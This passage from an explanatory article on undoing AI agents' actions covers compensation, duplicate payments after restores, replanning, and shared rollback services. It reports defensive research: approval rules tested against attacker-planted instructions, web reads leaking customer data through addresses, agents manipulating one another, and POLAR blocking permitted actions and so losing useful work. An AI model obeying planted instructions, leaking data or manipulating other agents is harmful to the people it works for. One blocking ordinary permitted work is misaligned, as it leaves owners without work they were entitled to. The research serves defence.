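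The extra time and computation needed varied widely between tasks. On the shop's tasks, RAC was slightly faster than the ordinary agent, but on the telecoms tasks it used 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with the ordinary agent's 49,000. Compensation can also be repeated far more than necessary. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in the permanent breakdown task, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. With real bookings, each might have incurred a fee.

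RAC has a dangerous gap for agents that send messages. If it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every such tool would interrupt harmless work, such as printing text to a screen. But if nobody has listed a correction as the compensation for an email, RAC could finish its rollback and leave the false promise uncorrected in 300 inboxes.

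RAC also normally starts only when a tool reports an error, and no tool reported one in the lamp case. An owner could add a written check, such as "flag any order for more than 200 lamps", that would trigger RAC.

Preparing a compensation doesn't guarantee that it will work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback as a procedure, including the compensating transactions for outside systems, and putting stricter controls on effects that can't be reversed. Before it has to cancel a real order, the shop might learn from a trial cancellation that the supplier accepts cancellations only by phone.

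### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the agent pays the supplier, but its computer crashes before saving the confirmation. When the operator restores the agent's memory from a minute before the payment, the agent sees the invoice as unpaid and pays it again.

*UndoBench* (2026) tests agents in 12 workflows where a failure occurs after a change has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation. In some, the receiving system protects against repeated requests. An international transfer accepts an idempotency key, which lets the system discard duplicates, as the numbers Gray gave to instructions did. Git rejects a second release tag with the same name. But urgent pager messages, contract renewals and dividend payments have no such protection in the benchmark, so a repeated request can take effect twice.

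A key helps only if the agent reuses it. If the restored agent creates a new key, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment. The software should therefore save the key before it sends the payment, in a log that the operator doesn't roll back with the agent's memory. Before retrying, the agent can check this log and ask the bank whether the payment went through. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may retry.

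Rollback has other dangers besides duplicates. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of rollback security, concludes that an agent can resume unsafely even from a correctly restored checkpoint, partly because its effects on the outside world persist.

### How far back should the agent go?

When an owner changes an instruction partway through a task, restarting wastes good work, but carrying on may leave the old mistake in place. Zhai and colleagues propose going back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction.

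Suppose the agent has looked up prices (step 1), drafted a delivery plan (step 2), ordered 1,000 lamps (step 3), booked storage (step 4) and emailed the customers (step 5). The owner now says she wants only 100 lamps. Step 3 is the first to conflict with this, so the agent keeps steps 1 and 2, undoes or compensates for steps 3 to 5, cuts its memory back to the end of step 2 and plans again.

To see why this is the cheapest choice, let *k* be the last step the agent keeps. The cost is

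cost(*k*) = compensation after step *k* + work discarded after step *k*

If *k* is 3 or more, the conflicting order remains. If *k* is 0 or 1, the agent discards more work without removing any further conflict. The best choice is therefore *k* = 2. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- Only actions that are compensable or irreversible can conflict with the new instruction.
- Going back further never reduces the cost of compensation.
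- Going back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

The assumption about compensation can fail if cancelling several things together is cheaper, as when a travel firm refunds a whole package but charges for cancelling the hotel alone. The assumption about conflicts can also fail, as in the lamp case if the agent changed the stock record before placing the order. An agent following the rule wouldn't look for that change, because it counts as reversible, so the false figure would remain unless the agent noticed it while replanning.

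Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as organising an event. Immediately after the agent took its first compensable or irreversible action, it received a new instruction that contradicted that action. The table shows averages for the model DeepSeek-V3. A separate copy of the same model scored the quality of the result from 1 to 5.

| Method | Quality | Wasted steps | Undo actions | Total steps | Tokens |
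|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 27.6 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 30.2 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new instruction | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 28.2 | 137,000 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the small difference in quality could be due to chance. But the rule saved only about three steps in total and used 17% more tokens. For people outside the task, the reduction in undo actions probably matters more, since each one might be a cancellation or correction that somebody has to deal with.

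The timing in this test favours the rule, because the new instruction arrives when there is almost nothing to undo. In a separate test with a simulated model, the average number of wasted steps was zero when the instruction came before any compensable or irreversible action, and 2.1 when it came after all of them. A full restart wasted 7.67 steps when the instruction came that late.

Zhai and colleagues' definitions also give each action one fixed class. An agent that still treated the stock record as reversible a day later would restore the old figure and leave the second supplier's order cancelled. The software should therefore check who has used each action's result and update the action's class before applying the rule. The rule may also discard good work, because it undoes every step after the conflict, whereas selective undo would keep later steps that had nothing to do with the lamps.

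### What it costs to refuse or to ask

A stricter design blocks an action unless the software can find a way to undo it. In POLAR, a person lists what reverses each tool's effects and scores each reversal from 0 to 1. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. For example, if cancelling a booking has a loss score of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7 and the agent can't make it.

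Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. The average task-completion score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell for the two that had scored highest without POLAR. One of those two also fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. Strong agents may make fewer mistakes for POLAR to block, but still lose useful actions. The scores don't measure prevented harm, so they can't be used to judge whether it outweighed the lost work.

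Asking a person for approval loses less work but takes that person's time. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs without rerunning the agents. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the researchers could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of the runs where it succeeded.

| When the software asks | Attack actions caught, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
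|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Under the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Under the session guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard requests approval before any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Opening a web page can count as such a call, because the address can carry information, such as a customer's name, to whoever runs the site.

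The guard caught 11 extra attack actions only because it treats reading the web as a possible leak. This supports treating web access that way, but it doesn't show that the guard stops attacks in general. "Caught" means only that the software would have asked for approval, which a person might have given.

The number of approval requests is a problem for all of these rules. Of the 770 ordinary tasks that the agent completed successfully, only 119 (15%) would have run without interruption under the session guard. If each request took 30 seconds, the 1,904 requests would take about 16 hours. Saving a copy of a file before the agent changes it can make approval unnecessary, but in this sample it removed only one request from the ordinary runs.

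### The case for shared rollback services

A shop can hold its own orders and keep its own logs, but it can't make a supplier or a bank cancel anything. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue for shared systems that would let people request and carry out the reversal of an agent's actions. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues expect agents to increase demand for such services and create a need for them where none exist.

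Rollback could help contain a malicious message that spreads from agent to agent, because whoever runs the channel could withdraw it before more agents read it. Rollback could also make people more willing to trade. Two users might let their agents do business on condition that an independent monitor can reverse the deal if one agent has manipulated the other. A rollback service is useful even if few companies offer it, unlike a communication protocol, which both sides have to adopt.

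Merchants have reasons to resist cancellations. Chan and colleagues point out that a merchant can't easily predict demand if the share of cancelled orders varies a lot, and that someone has to review the requests. They suggest that governments could step in where the benefits outweigh these costs, as the United States did by giving consumers the right to dispute credit card charges.

Easy rollback may also make owners careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose one order in 200 is wrong, each cancellation costs the supplier $600, and the shop can catch every mistake by spending $2 to check each order. Checking prevents an average loss of $3 per order, which is more than it costs. But if the shop can cancel for free, it saves $2 per order by skipping the check, and the supplier bears the average loss of $3. A cancellation fee of more than $400 would make the check worthwhile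 for the shop. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar approach through insurance, with premiums and deductibles for those who want access to rollback. They also ask whether access should depend on how reliable the agent is.

People could abuse rollback if cancellation is free. For example, a shop's agent could order 100 lamps from each of five suppliers and keep only the order that arrives first. The suppliers would prepare 500 lamps for a customer who wants 100. People could do this already, but agents make it almost effortless. A fee for each cancelled order would discourage it and still let a shop undo an occasional mistake.

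The drawbacks of delay are harder to avoid. If every payment stayed reversible for two days, a cautious supplier would wait two days before shipping. At 8% interest a year, a two-day wait for $20,000 costs the supplier only about $9, but a customer who needs the lamps tomorrow would have to buy them elsewhere. The supplier also couldn't safely use the money to pay its own suppliers in the meantime, which is one reason payment systems make payments final.

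A cancellation fee that rises as the supplier does more work would avoid much of this delay. For the lamp order, cancellation might be free for an hour, then cost $100 until packing starts and $600 until the lorry leaves. The supplier could start work immediately because the fee would cover its costs, and the shop would have a reason to check the order early. Agents could use such terms only if suppliers published the fees and deadlines in a form that software can read, and updated them as each order progressed.
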